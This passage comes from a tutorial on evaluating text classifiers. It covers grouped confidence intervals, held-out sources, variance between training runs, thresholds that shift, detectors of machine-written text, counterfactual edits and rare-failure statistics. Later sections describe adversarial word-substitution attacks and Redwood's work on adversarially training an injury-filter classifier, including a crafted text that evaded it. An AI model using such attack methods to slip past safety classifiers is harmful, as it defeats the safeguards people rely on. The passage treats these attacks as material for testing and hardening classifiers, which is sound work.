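The method works poorly with few groups. Anglin tested it on simulated data from a classifier with 90% accuracy and an r of about 0.1, with about 30 texts from each person. With fewer than 20 people, the 95% intervals contained the true accuracy less than 90% of the time. An interval calculated from the design effect did better when it also used the t distribution, which allows for how hard it is to estimate variation from a few groups. With 20 people, that interval contained the true accuracy in 94.7% of simulations, as did a version of the bootstrap that redraws the texts within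 each drawn person and adds an imaginary person with one correct and one wrong label.

There is no agreed minimum number of groups. *GYROval* (2026) gives the usual minimum as about 50, and warns that with 11 to 20 groups, a test designed for a 5% false positive rate can have an actual rate of 8% to 12%. Few developers have even 20 labelled websites. *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026) cites advice to correct for the small number of groups when there are fewer than 30. That study had 22, and the correction increased its main p-value from 0.0002 to 0.0018, which did not change the conclusion.

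### Five held-out sources

Suppose a developer leaves out each of five websites in turn and measures accuracies of 92%, 88%, 85%, 79% and 71%, each on 1,000 reviews. The mean is 83%, and the standard deviation between websites is 8.2 points. With five values, the t distribution has four degrees of freedom and its multiplier is 2.776, so the 95% interval for the mean is

83 ± 2.776 × 8.2 / √5 = 83 ± 10.2

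or about 73% to 93%. Treating the 5,000 reviews as independent would give 82% to 84%. The cluster bootstrap, drawing five websites at a time, would give about 76% to 89%, which is also too narrow.

Collecting more reviews per website would hardly reduce the margin of error. With 1,000 reviews per website, chance contributes only about 1.2 points to the spread between websites, and removing it entirely would reduce the margin from 10.2 to about 10.1 points. Using ten websites that varied as much as these five would reduce it to about 5.9 points, and using 20 would reduce it to about 3.8.

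This calculation treats the websites as independent random draws from the population of websites where the classifier will be used, with accuracies that roughly follow a normal distribution. Developers more often use websites that were easy to collect, and if these resemble one another more than they resemble a new website, the interval is too narrow. Leave-one-source-out scores are not quite independent either, because any two of the models share most of their training data. Accuracies also cannot exceed 100%, so a few very low values are more likely than the normal distribution implies. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) suggests a Bayesian model for small grouped datasets that draws each group's accuracy from a beta distribution, which stays between 0 and 100%. With five sources, its results will depend partly on the developer's assumptions.

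The interval of 73% to 93% is for the average over many websites, while a developer about to add a sixth needs to know how the classifier will do on that one. Under the same assumptions, the 95% range for a single new website is

83 ± 2.776 × 8.2 × √(1 + 1/5) = 83 ± 25

or from 58% to the maximum of 100%. A simpler calculation needs no normal distribution. If the sixth website is no different in kind from the other five, each of the six is equally likely to be the worst. The chance that accuracy on the new one will be below 71% is therefore one in six.

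A report should give all five accuracies, since a mean of 83% could also come from five websites between 82% and 84%. It should name the website with the lowest accuracy, so that the developer can read the errors there and check whether the new website shares their causes. With 1,000 reviews, the 71% has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so sampling error alone does not explain the low score. But the lowest scores from studies with different numbers of sources are not comparable. If accuracies are normally distributed with this mean and spread, the lowest of five will average about 73% and the lowest of 20 about 68%.

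### Retrained copies of one model

A score also depends on the training run. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of BERT on the sentence-pair dataset MNLI. All started from the same pretrained model and differed only in the initial weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples. On MNLI's development set, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. HANS, the set designed to make a common shortcut fail, includes sentence pairs that swap subject and object, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor". Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66%.

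Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, trained several models ten times each. To explain why a model's accuracy varied between runs, they split the variance into a part that would remain if its answers varied independently and a part that arises because answers change together. The table gives results for BERT, in percentage points.

| Test set | Texts | Standard deviation between runs | If answers varied independently |
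|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI development set | Natural | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| EQUATE, natural part | Natural | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| HANS | From templates | 1.51 | 0.10 |
| Numerical stress test | From templates | 3.76 | 0.33 |

The cause is similar to that of the design effect. HANS contains many sentences built from the same template, so a copy of BERT that gets one right tends to get the others right. Test sets of natural text were more stable, so scores on reviews from a second website will probably vary less than scores on HANS. If the website is unusual and its reviews all follow one format, though, scores might vary more like those on HANS.

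A shifted development set does not remove this variation. Zhou and colleagues used 80% of each stress test to choose among checkpoints and tested on the remaining 20%. Average accuracy on HANS was 64.3%, up from 61.6% when they chose checkpoints on MNLI, but the standard deviation between runs stayed at about 1.5 points. On the numerical test, accuracy rose by seven points and the standard deviation fell from 3.5 to 2.6, but the standard deviation tripled on a test of overlapping words.

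Scores can vary a lot between training runs even when the test data isn't shifted. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) trained a model on several language tasks, using five seeds for each. The variances it reports correspond to standard deviations from about 0.3 points on the most stable task to 4.3 on the least stable. In *Persuasion Index* (2026), ten runs of RoBERTa averaged 69.7% accuracy on one dataset, with a standard deviation of 13.9 points.

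Some of this variation is luck with a particular test set. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) trained two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. The smaller model's test error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 points across runs, but the estimated standard deviation over all such texts was only 0.21. The better copies had mostly been lucky, and the top 15% by validation score beat the average test accuracy by only 0.09 points. For the larger model, the two standard deviations were 2.24 and 2.08, so its copies really differed in quality.

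A developer comparing two training methods should therefore train each several times and report the mean and spread for every held-out source. Anyone releasing a particular model needs that model's own scores, because it may perform worse than the average over ten runs. More runs also cannot replace more sources. Even if the five accuracies in the earlier example were averages over many runs, the margin would still be close to ten points.

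### A threshold on a new source

A threshold can fail on a new source even when the classifier still ranks texts well. Suppose a detector of malicious prompts gives harmless prompts normally distributed scores, and the developer sets the threshold 2.33 standard deviations above their mean, so that 1% of them exceed it. If harmless prompts from a new source score one standard deviation higher, perhaps because they are long and contain instructions, the threshold is only 1.33 standard deviations above their mean, and about 9% of them exceed it.

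| Rise in the scores of harmless prompts | False alarms |
|---|---|
| None | 1% |
| Half a standard deviation | 3.4% |
| One standard deviation | 9.2% |
| Two standard deviations | 37% |

AUC may not reveal that scores have shifted on a new source. If the scores of malicious and harmless prompts have the same spread and the malicious ones average three standard deviations higher, the AUC is 0.983. When both classes score one standard deviation higher on the new source, the AUC there is still 0.983 because the order of the prompts has not changed, but a fixed threshold flags more harmless prompts. Fomin's detector, for example, wrongly flagged far more office emails when its training data contained none.

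The threshold is also uncertain without any shift, because it depends on a handful of texts. With 1,000 harmless prompts, the developer sets it so that ten exceed it. The true false-alarm rate will then lie between about 0.5% and 1.8% in 95% of such samples, and the range is wider if many of the prompts come from the same few users. Liang and Li (2026), in *Steer-to-Detect*, prove a bound for thresholds set on n human-written texts in this way. With probability 1 − δ, the true rate differs from the target by at most

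√( log(2/δ) / (2n) ) + 1/n

For n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, that is 4.4 points, much more than the range above, because the bound must hold for any target rate. The bound also assumes that future human-written texts come from the same distribution as the n texts. Liang and Li show that when the distributions shift, both false alarms and missed detections can increase.

Their experiments also show how much a result can depend on which source is missing from training. They trained RoBERTa detectors on human texts and one language model's output, then tested them on the output of other models. The detector trained on Claude Instant caught 99.8% of that model's texts at a false-alarm rate of 1%, but only 14% of ChatGPT's. The detector trained on Google's PaLM caught over 99% of the texts from both of those models. Testing only one of these detectors on ChatGPT's texts would have misled a developer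 about the other.

To test whether a threshold transfers, the developer should set it without using the held-out source, then count the false alarms on that source. Setting it on the held-out source's own scores fixes the false-alarm rate in advance, so the test can't show whether the threshold transfers. If it does not transfer, the developer can set a new threshold for each source. This requires only texts from the class that must not trigger an alarm, which are often easy to find. For example, the developer of a detector for machine-written text can use human texts written before chatbots were common.

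### Why confidence can stay high

Many classifiers give a probability with each label, and their users may want to act only on labels with high probabilities. A classifier is *calibrated* if these probabilities match how often it is right, so that about 90% of the labels it gives a probability of 90% are correct. Like accuracy, calibration depends on where the texts come from.

A classifier usually adds up evidence for each label and converts the total into a probability. Suppose that on one website, nearly every review with the phrase "save your money" is negative, and training gives the phrase enough weight to produce a confidence of 98%. On a second website, users often write "save your money for the sequel" in favourable reviews. The classifier is still 98% confident that these reviews are negative, because its calculation doesn't account for the phrase's change in meaning. A shortcut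 can produce confident errors on a new source for the same reason.

A common correction, *temperature scaling*, divides the total by a constant chosen on a development set, which brings extreme probabilities closer to 50%. If the developer chooses the constant on a random set, the probabilities will match accuracy on familiar texts but may still be far too high on other texts. Temperature scaling also does not help a classifier that leaves uncertain texts to a person. Such a system depends on the order of the confidences, which this kind of rescaling rarely changes, as Rabanser and Papernot (2025) point out in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* They treat the effect of a shift as a separate source of error that calls for other methods.

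### A detector of machine-written text

Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, give a detailed example of high confidence on unfamiliar text. They trained all of RoBERTa's parameters to separate human-written text from machine-written text. On familiar data, this simple detector matched or beat most of the specialised ones they compared it with. On a benchmark of scientific peer reviews, it caught all the reviews written by GPT-4o at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, while the benchmark's own detector caught 63.5%.

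They then trained detectors on one benchmark and tested them on the others. The table gives the percentage of machine-written texts caught at a false-alarm rate of 1%. IntelLabs is the peer-review benchmark, MAGE covers ten kinds of text, FAID covers academic writing, and MIRAGE covers five kinds.

| Trained on | IntelLabs | MAGE | FAID | MIRAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IntelLabs | 99.9% | 3.4% | 34.0% | 26.2% |
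| MAGE | 52.9% | 80.1% | 3.8% | 24.2% |
| FAID | 83.2% | 3.5% | 92.4% | 37.5% |
| MIRAGE | 89.1% | 11.9% | 4.2% | 78.4% |

The detector trained on MIRAGE had an AUC of 0.920 on FAID but caught only 4.2% of the machine-written texts there. Training on several benchmarks together did not solve the problem. The best detector trained this way reached an AUC of 0.828 on FAID and 0.610 on MAGE when those benchmarks were missing from its training data.

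In a milder test, Shen and colleagues held out one of MAGE's ten kinds of text at a time but kept the same language models as sources of machine-written text. On average, the detectors caught 58.8% of machine-written texts at a 1% false-alarm rate, ranging from 27.4% for news summaries to 86.6% for online debates. Applying the calculation used for the five websites to these ten results gives a 95% interval of 46% to 71% for the average.

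Over the ten tests, the detectors classified 5,000 human-written and 5,000 machine-written texts. They gave 99.4% of the texts a probability of machine authorship of at most 5% or at least 95%, but only 69% of these near-certain classifications were correct. Nearly all the errors were false alarms, since 3,019 of the human texts (60.4%) received a probability of at least 95%. Having a person check only the remaining 0.6% of texts would have missed almost all the errors.

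Yet the average AUC was 0.934, because most machine-written texts scored even closer to 100% than the human ones. A threshold inside that narrow range can still separate many of them from the human texts, but finding it requires human texts from the new domain. Shen and colleagues set each domain's 1% threshold on the 500 human texts in its test set, so each threshold depends on about five texts. A threshold carried over from the training domains could have had a very different false-alarm rate.

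Their remedy uses ten human and ten machine-written texts from the new domain. They train a small set of extra parameters in advance so that three training steps on those 20 texts are enough to adapt the detector. They then combine the original detector's probability, p, with the adapted detector's, q:

combined probability = w · p + (1 − w) · q, where w = 2 · |p − 0.5|

The original detector therefore counts for more when it is confident.

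| Detector | AUC | Caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.934 | 58.8% |
| Adapted | 0.938 | 62.5% |
| Combined | 0.947 | 69.0% |

The combined detector caught more texts than the original in nine of the ten domains. The average gain was 10.2 points, with a 95% interval of about 4 to 16 calculated from the ten differences. However, Shen and colleagues tried several ways of combining the detectors on these same domains and reported the best, which tends to exaggerate the gain. They also used a single random seed, so the experiment does not show how much the results would vary between training runs.

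The combination improves the ranking but does not correct the overconfidence. If p is at least 0.95, then w is at least 0.9 and the combined probability is at least 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.86, whatever the adapted detector outputs. The 60.4% of human texts that the original detector confidently classified as machine-written would therefore all stay above a threshold of 0.5. To benefit from the better ranking, a developer would still need enough human texts from the new domain to set a new threshold, and the ten used for adaptation are too few to set one for a false-alarm rate of 1%.

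## Testing robustness methods: edited texts, attacks and rare failures

Researchers have proposed many methods for making classifiers "robust", but they use the word for several properties. Take the review "I was bored from the first scene to the last", which any sentiment classifier should mark as negative. A developer may also want:

- *Robustness to new sources.* The classifier recognises the same complaint in a one-line comment on another website.
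- *Sensitivity to small edits that change the label.* It switches to positive when "bored" becomes "gripped".
- *Robustness to attack.* It stays with negative when someone trying to fool it writes "wearied" for "bored".
- *Reliability on rare inputs.* It almost never fails, even on odd reviews that turn up once in ten thousand.

A classifier can have one of these properties and lack the others. The second and third can even conflict, because a classifier that ignores most changes of wording is hard to fool but may also miss the change from "bored" to "gripped". In the extreme case, a classifier that labels every review negative never changes its answer under attack, but it gets one review wrong in every pair where an edit reverses the correct label. A development set that measures only one property can therefore favour a method that harms another. D'Amour and colleagues saw signs of this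 in their 100 copies of BERT, whose scores on one stress test mostly had little relation to their scores on another.

### Reviews edited to reverse the verdict

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers to rewrite IMDB reviews so that the opposite label would apply, while keeping each review coherent and making no unnecessary changes. The reviews came from the training half of the IMDB dataset, excluding the longest fifth. Some workers swapped adjectives, some put praise in sarcastic quotation marks, and one changed "3 stars out of 10" to 8. Two workers edited each review. The researchers rejected about 2% of the edits and randomly kept one per review. This gave 2,440 pairs, which they divided into 1,707 for training, 245 for development and 488 for testing.

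The table shows accuracy on the 488 original test reviews and on their edited versions. The linear model weighs word counts.

| Training reviews | Linear, original | Linear, edited | BERT, original | BERT, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,707 original | 80.0% | 51.0% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| 1,707 edited | 58.3% | 91.2% | 80.4% | 90.8% |
| Both of these | 83.7% | 87.3% | 88.5% | 95.1% |
| 3,400 original | 85.1% | 54.3% | 90.2% | 86.1% |
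| 19,000 original | 87.8% | 60.9% | 93.2% | 88.3% |
| 19,000 original and 1,707 edited | 87.8% | 76.2% | 93.2% | 93.9% |

After training on the 1,707 originals, the linear model did no better than guessing on edited reviews, and training on 19,000 originals raised its accuracy there to only 60.9%. It had learned to associate "romantic" with praise and "horror" with criticism. The workers left such words alone because they express no opinion, so in the edited reviews they appear with the opposite label. Films reviewed in both the training and test sets could have the same effect, since a name that helps the model classify an original review would point to the wrong label once the review is edited. Kaushik and colleagues do not mention keeping each film's reviews on one side of their split.

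BERT lost only about five points on the edited reviews. But after training on both original and edited reviews, it scored higher on the edited ones (95.1%) than on the originals (88.5%), which suggests that it had also learned the habits of the workers who edited them. The workers often inserted words such as "great", "best" and "amazing", and a separate BERT model could tell edited reviews from originals 77.3% of the time. The edited reviews are in effect a separate source, so a method that trains on them has an advantage on a development set edited by the same workers.

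A second set of edits, by other people, helps to check for this. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, edited the same 488 test reviews and 100 of the development reviews. Three researchers spent about 70 hours writing and checking the edits, or seven minutes per review. In one review, a viewer who had been "extremely tolerant" and felt "quite sick by the end" became "extremely amused" and "quite happy".

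A *contrast set* for a text x is a sample from

{(x′, y′) : d(x, x′) < ε}

where y′ is the correct label of x′ and d measures how far two texts are apart. The samples usually have a different label from x. Gardner and colleagues left the judgement of distance to the experts instead of defining d mathematically. They also kept classifiers out of the editing, so that the edits would not target one model's weaknesses.

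BERT's accuracy was 93.8% on the original reviews and 84.2% on the edited ones, and it got both versions right in 77.8% of pairs. The two error rates, 6.2% and 15.8%, add up to about the share of pairs with at least one error, so BERT hardly ever got both versions wrong. When it failed on a pair, it almost always gave both versions the same label. The researchers also labeled a sample of reviews that their colleagues had edited. They scored 94.3% on the originals and 93.9% on the edits, so the edited reviews were not noticeably harder for people.

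The drop of 9.6 points is about twice the 4.9-point drop that Kaushik and colleagues found for BERT after training on 19,000 original reviews. Expert edits may be harder to classify than those of crowd workers. But the two scores on edited reviews, 84.2% and 88.3%, are a little under two standard errors apart, so the difference could be due to chance.

A developer who trains on the crowd workers' edits can use the experts' edits as a separate test. The 100 expert-edited development reviews are too few to choose between similar methods, because a score of 84% on them has a standard error of 3.7 points. Gardner and colleagues warn that contrast sets have only "negative predictive power". A low score reveals a fault, but a high score doesn't rule one out, because nobody can write every possible edit.

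### Training on edited texts

Training on edited reviews may also help a classifier on text from new sources. Kaushik and colleagues trained five kinds of model on 3,400 reviews, either all original or half edited, and tested them on Amazon reviews, Yelp reviews and Twitter posts. The half-edited set gave better results in 14 of the 15 comparisons. BERT's accuracy rose from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon, from 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp and from 79.3% to 82.9% on Twitter.

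Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, found no such benefit in language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They trained RoBERTa on three sets:

- 1,700 examples from the SNLI dataset
- those 1,700 and edited versions of them by Kaushik's workers, 8,300 in all
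- 8,300 unedited SNLI examples

They then tested the models on MNLI, which has the same task but takes its text from other sources. Adding the edits to the 1,700 originals helped, but the median model trained with edits did no better than the median model trained on 8,300 unedited examples, possibly because an edited sentence repeats most of its original. The set with edits contained 42,500 distinct four-word sequences, while the unedited set of the same size contained 60,200.

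The model trained with edits did worse than either of the others on a test that adds "and false is not true" to MNLI sentences without changing the correct label. Huang and colleagues suspect that the edits strengthened an association between negation and contradiction. The word lists of Kaushik and colleagues fit this explanation, since "no" is among the words that workers most often inserted to turn an entailed sentence into a contradiction.

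The two findings concern different tasks and may both be right. Huang and colleagues argue that there is no clear reason to pay for edits as training data if writing a new example takes as long as editing an old one. The case for edits is even weaker for film reviews, because ordinary reviews come with free star ratings, while each edit took a worker about five minutes and cost 65 cents. Kaushik and colleagues report no scores on Amazon, Yelp or Twitter for models trained on all 19,000 originals, so their results do not show whether edits are better than using more of IMDB.

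Researchers have continued to study when such edits help, for example in *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2020) and *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021). *PairCFR* (2024) trains on the pairs with contrastive learning, which moves apart a model's representations of texts with different labels. Whichever method developers try, they need to test it on a held-out source to show that it improves performance on new sources, since a gain on edited reviews may not carry over. Huang and colleagues still recommend edited texts for evaluation.

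### Word substitutions

Attacks test whether a classifier's label stays the same when a text is reworded without changing its meaning. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) let an attacker replace any word in an IMDB review with one of up to eight similar words, as long as the change did not make the text much less probable under a language model. The median review had 10³¹ permitted versions. The researchers searched these with a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of altered reviews and repeatedly changes and combines them until the classifier mislabels one.

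A normally trained convolutional network classified 89% of unaltered reviews correctly, but only 8% under attack. In one case, replacing "found" with "discovered" in "I've finally found a movie worse than" was enough to change the predicted label from negative to positive. These were small networks without a pretrained language model, so the 8% figure is not an estimate for current classifiers.

The search can miss a version that would have worked, so accuracy under attack is an upper limit on accuracy against every permitted version. Jia and colleagues also calculated a lower limit:

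1. For each word, find the smallest and largest value of every coordinate in the number lists that represent its permitted replacements.
2. Use these ranges to calculate the range of possible values in the next layer of the network, and continue to the output.
3. Count the review as *certified* if the label is correct for every output in the final range.

This gives

certified accuracy ≤ accuracy against all versions ≤ accuracy under attack

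The same calculation gives an upper limit on the worst loss, and training can reduce this limit. The training objective was (1 − κ) · ordinary loss + κ · limit on the worst loss, where κ sets how much weight the altered reviews get. The table shows results for the convolutional network on 1,000 test reviews.

| Training | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.1% | 7.9% |
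| With four randomly altered copies of each review | 0.3% | 35.2% |
| With the limit on the worst loss | 74.2% | 75.0% |

For the second network, accuracy against all versions could be anywhere between 0.3% and 35.2%, so a better attack might reveal that it is much weaker than it looks. The third network has a firm guarantee, but its accuracy on unaltered reviews was 81%, eight points below that of the normal network. A developer who uses the method has to choose κ by weighing accuracy on unaltered reviews against accuracy on all versions. Jia and colleagues made such choices on a development set whose films did not appear in the training data.

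The guarantee covers only replacements from the fixed lists, not typing errors or added sentences. Treating all similar words as the same word would not give a better guarantee. When Jia and colleagues linked every word to its neighbours, and those to theirs, 19,122 of the 50,000 words ended up in one group, which included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". A classifier that treated these words alike would resist every substitution among them, but it could not tell praise from criticism.

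More recent work uses language models to find attacks. In *A new way to test how well AI systems classify text*, an article for MIT News, Chandler (2025) describes a system by Xu, Veeramachaneni and colleagues. It alters a sentence and uses a language model to check whether the meaning is still the same. An attack succeeds if the meaning stays the same but the classifier's label changes. Most successful attacks changed a single word. In some applications, about 30 of the 30,000 words in the vocabulary accounted for almost half of the changed labels.

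The researchers also retrained classifiers on the altered sentences. In one test, attacks succeeded 66% of the time against competing methods and 33.7% against theirs, but in other applications the improvement was as small as 2%. Chandler does not say whether the attack used in these tests also generated the retraining sentences. If it did, the classifier may have learned to handle the most influential words without becoming harder to fool in other ways. A language model can also overlook a real change of meaning, in which case the classifier was right to change its label. People should therefore check a sample of the successful attacks.

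### Separate attacks for development and testing

If a developer has used an attack to train or tune a classifier, the classifier may score well against that attack only because it recognises the attack's typical traces, such as unusual synonyms. The test should therefore use a different kind of attack. For example, if the attacks in development replaced words, those in the test might paraphrase whole sentences or add irrelevant ones.

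Testers also have to run the attack from scratch on the finished classifier. Suppose classifiers A and B each get 10% of altered reviews wrong, and their errors are unrelated. An attacker collects 1,000 altered reviews that fool A. A gets them all wrong, while B gets about 900 right. B looks far more robust, although an attacker who targeted B instead would find just as many failures. In a fair comparison, testers attack each classifier separately, with the same time or number of attempts for each.

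Old attack texts are still useful in development, for instance to check that an old fault has not returned in a new version of the classifier. But altered versions of a review are near-copies of it, so the developer should keep them on the same side of the split as the original.

### When ordinary failures are too rare to compare

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, tried to build a classifier that almost never fails. A language model added one sentence to short excerpts from stories, and the classifier had to block every continuation in which a character gets hurt. They set it to block any continuation to which it gave more than about a 0.2% probability of injury. At that threshold it also blocked about a quarter of harmless continuations, but raters found the continuations it let through almost as good as unfiltered ones.

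The researchers trained the first classifier on 166,210 labelled story excerpts with continuations. For the other three, they replaced some of this data with examples designed to fool earlier versions. People wrote 1,492 of these by hand, and a language model produced 12,514 paraphrases. Contractors wrote another 4,904 with a tool that highlights influential words and suggests replacements. The researchers then tested all four on 100,033 new examples, 2,447 of which contained an injury.

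| Attack examples in training | Injuries missed | Harmless continuations blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 of 2,447 | 25.5% |
| Handwritten | 3 of 2,447 | 27.0% |
| Handwritten and paraphrased | 2 of 2,447 | 27.8% |
| All three kinds | 2 of 2,447 | 24.5% |

These counts are too small to rank the classifiers. Two misses are compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from 0.01% to 0.30%, and three with a rate from 0.03% to 0.36%. If one classifier missed 0.08% of injuries and another missed 0.04%, the researchers would need about 58,000 injuries per classifier to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference on separate samples. Finding that many would mean labelling more than two million examples for each classifier. Testing both classifiers on the same examples would require fewer injuries, but still far more than 2,447.

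The attacks revealed a difference between the first and last classifiers that the random test could not have shown. With the tool, contractors needed 13 minutes on average to find an injury that the first classifier missed, and 26 minutes to find one that the last classifier missed. Without the tool, they needed 20 and 44 minutes. The last classifier took about twice as long to fool, but it had already trained on examples from both kinds of attack, so the doubling may not apply to an unfamiliar kind.

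In *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, Ziegler (writing as dmz, 2022) later said that the tone of the team's first announcement had been too positive. The training had not reduced the failure rate on random examples or removed flagrant failures. A colleague used the tool to write, in about 40 minutes, a continuation in which a man's eyes explode and he dies, and the classifier gave it a 0.10% probability of injury. Contractors had mostly written borderline cases, because their instructions rewarded lowering the classifier's score rather than describing worse injuries.

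dmz also suspects that much of the apparent gain came from the classifier recognising telltale signs of the attack examples. The team had updated the classifier only once while collecting examples with the tool, so contractors could keep using the same tricks. With more frequent updates, they would have had to find new ones. He does not consider the project proof that the approach fails, since better choices in training might have given better results.

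Each model needs its own attack, as an exchange in the comments on the post shows. Quintin Pope reported that GPT-3, a larger language model, recognised the injury in the exploding-eyes example when he asked it to go through the text step by step. Nate Thomas of the Redwood team replied that this was unsurprising, because the attack had targeted their classifier, and that what mattered was how easily the same tools could find a failure in the new model.

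### How many examples a rare-failure claim needs

Even a perfect result on a random test leaves room for failures. If a classifier fails with probability p on each of n independent examples, the chance of seeing no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 in the 3/n bound comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. If the last Redwood classifier had caught all 2,447 injuries, the 95% upper bound on its true miss rate would still have been 0.12%. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

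| Failure rate to rule out | Examples needed with no failures | Examples needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 470 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 47,000 |
| 0.001% | 300,000 | 470,000 |

The n counts only examples on which the failure could occur. For missed injuries, n is the 2,447 examples with an injury, not all 100,033. The rule also assumes that examples are independent. If 3,000 reviews cover only 100 films, and a classifier that fails on one review of a film fails on all of them, a perfect score rules out only failure rates above about 3%, not 0.1%. The rule applies only to text like the sample, so 30,000 ordinary prompts without a failure cannot support a claim about an attacker's prompts.

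If the developer retrains the classifier to correct a failure, the count has to start again on new examples. For development, collecting texts on which failures are likely is more efficient, such as texts that score just below the threshold or that people have written to cause errors. Failures on these texts help the developer improve the classifier, but their frequency can't be used to estimate how often the classifier will fail in use.

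The table gives a suitable development set and a separate test set for each claim.

| Claim about the classifier | Development set | Separate test set |
|---|---|---|
| It works on new films | Reviews of films absent from training | Reviews of other films, absent from both earlier sets |
| It works on new sources | One or more held-out sources | A source that influenced no choice |
| It notices small edits that change the label | Original and edited pairs | Pairs from other reviews, edited by other people |
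| It resists a fixed list of word substitutions | Certified accuracy and ordinary accuracy on held-out films | The same two measures on new films |
| It resists deliberate attack | Several kinds of attack, repeated after each change to the classifier | Another kind of attack, started afresh on the finished classifier |
| It fails on fewer than one in N ordinary texts | Texts chosen because failures are likely | At least 3N random, independent texts from actual use, with no failures |
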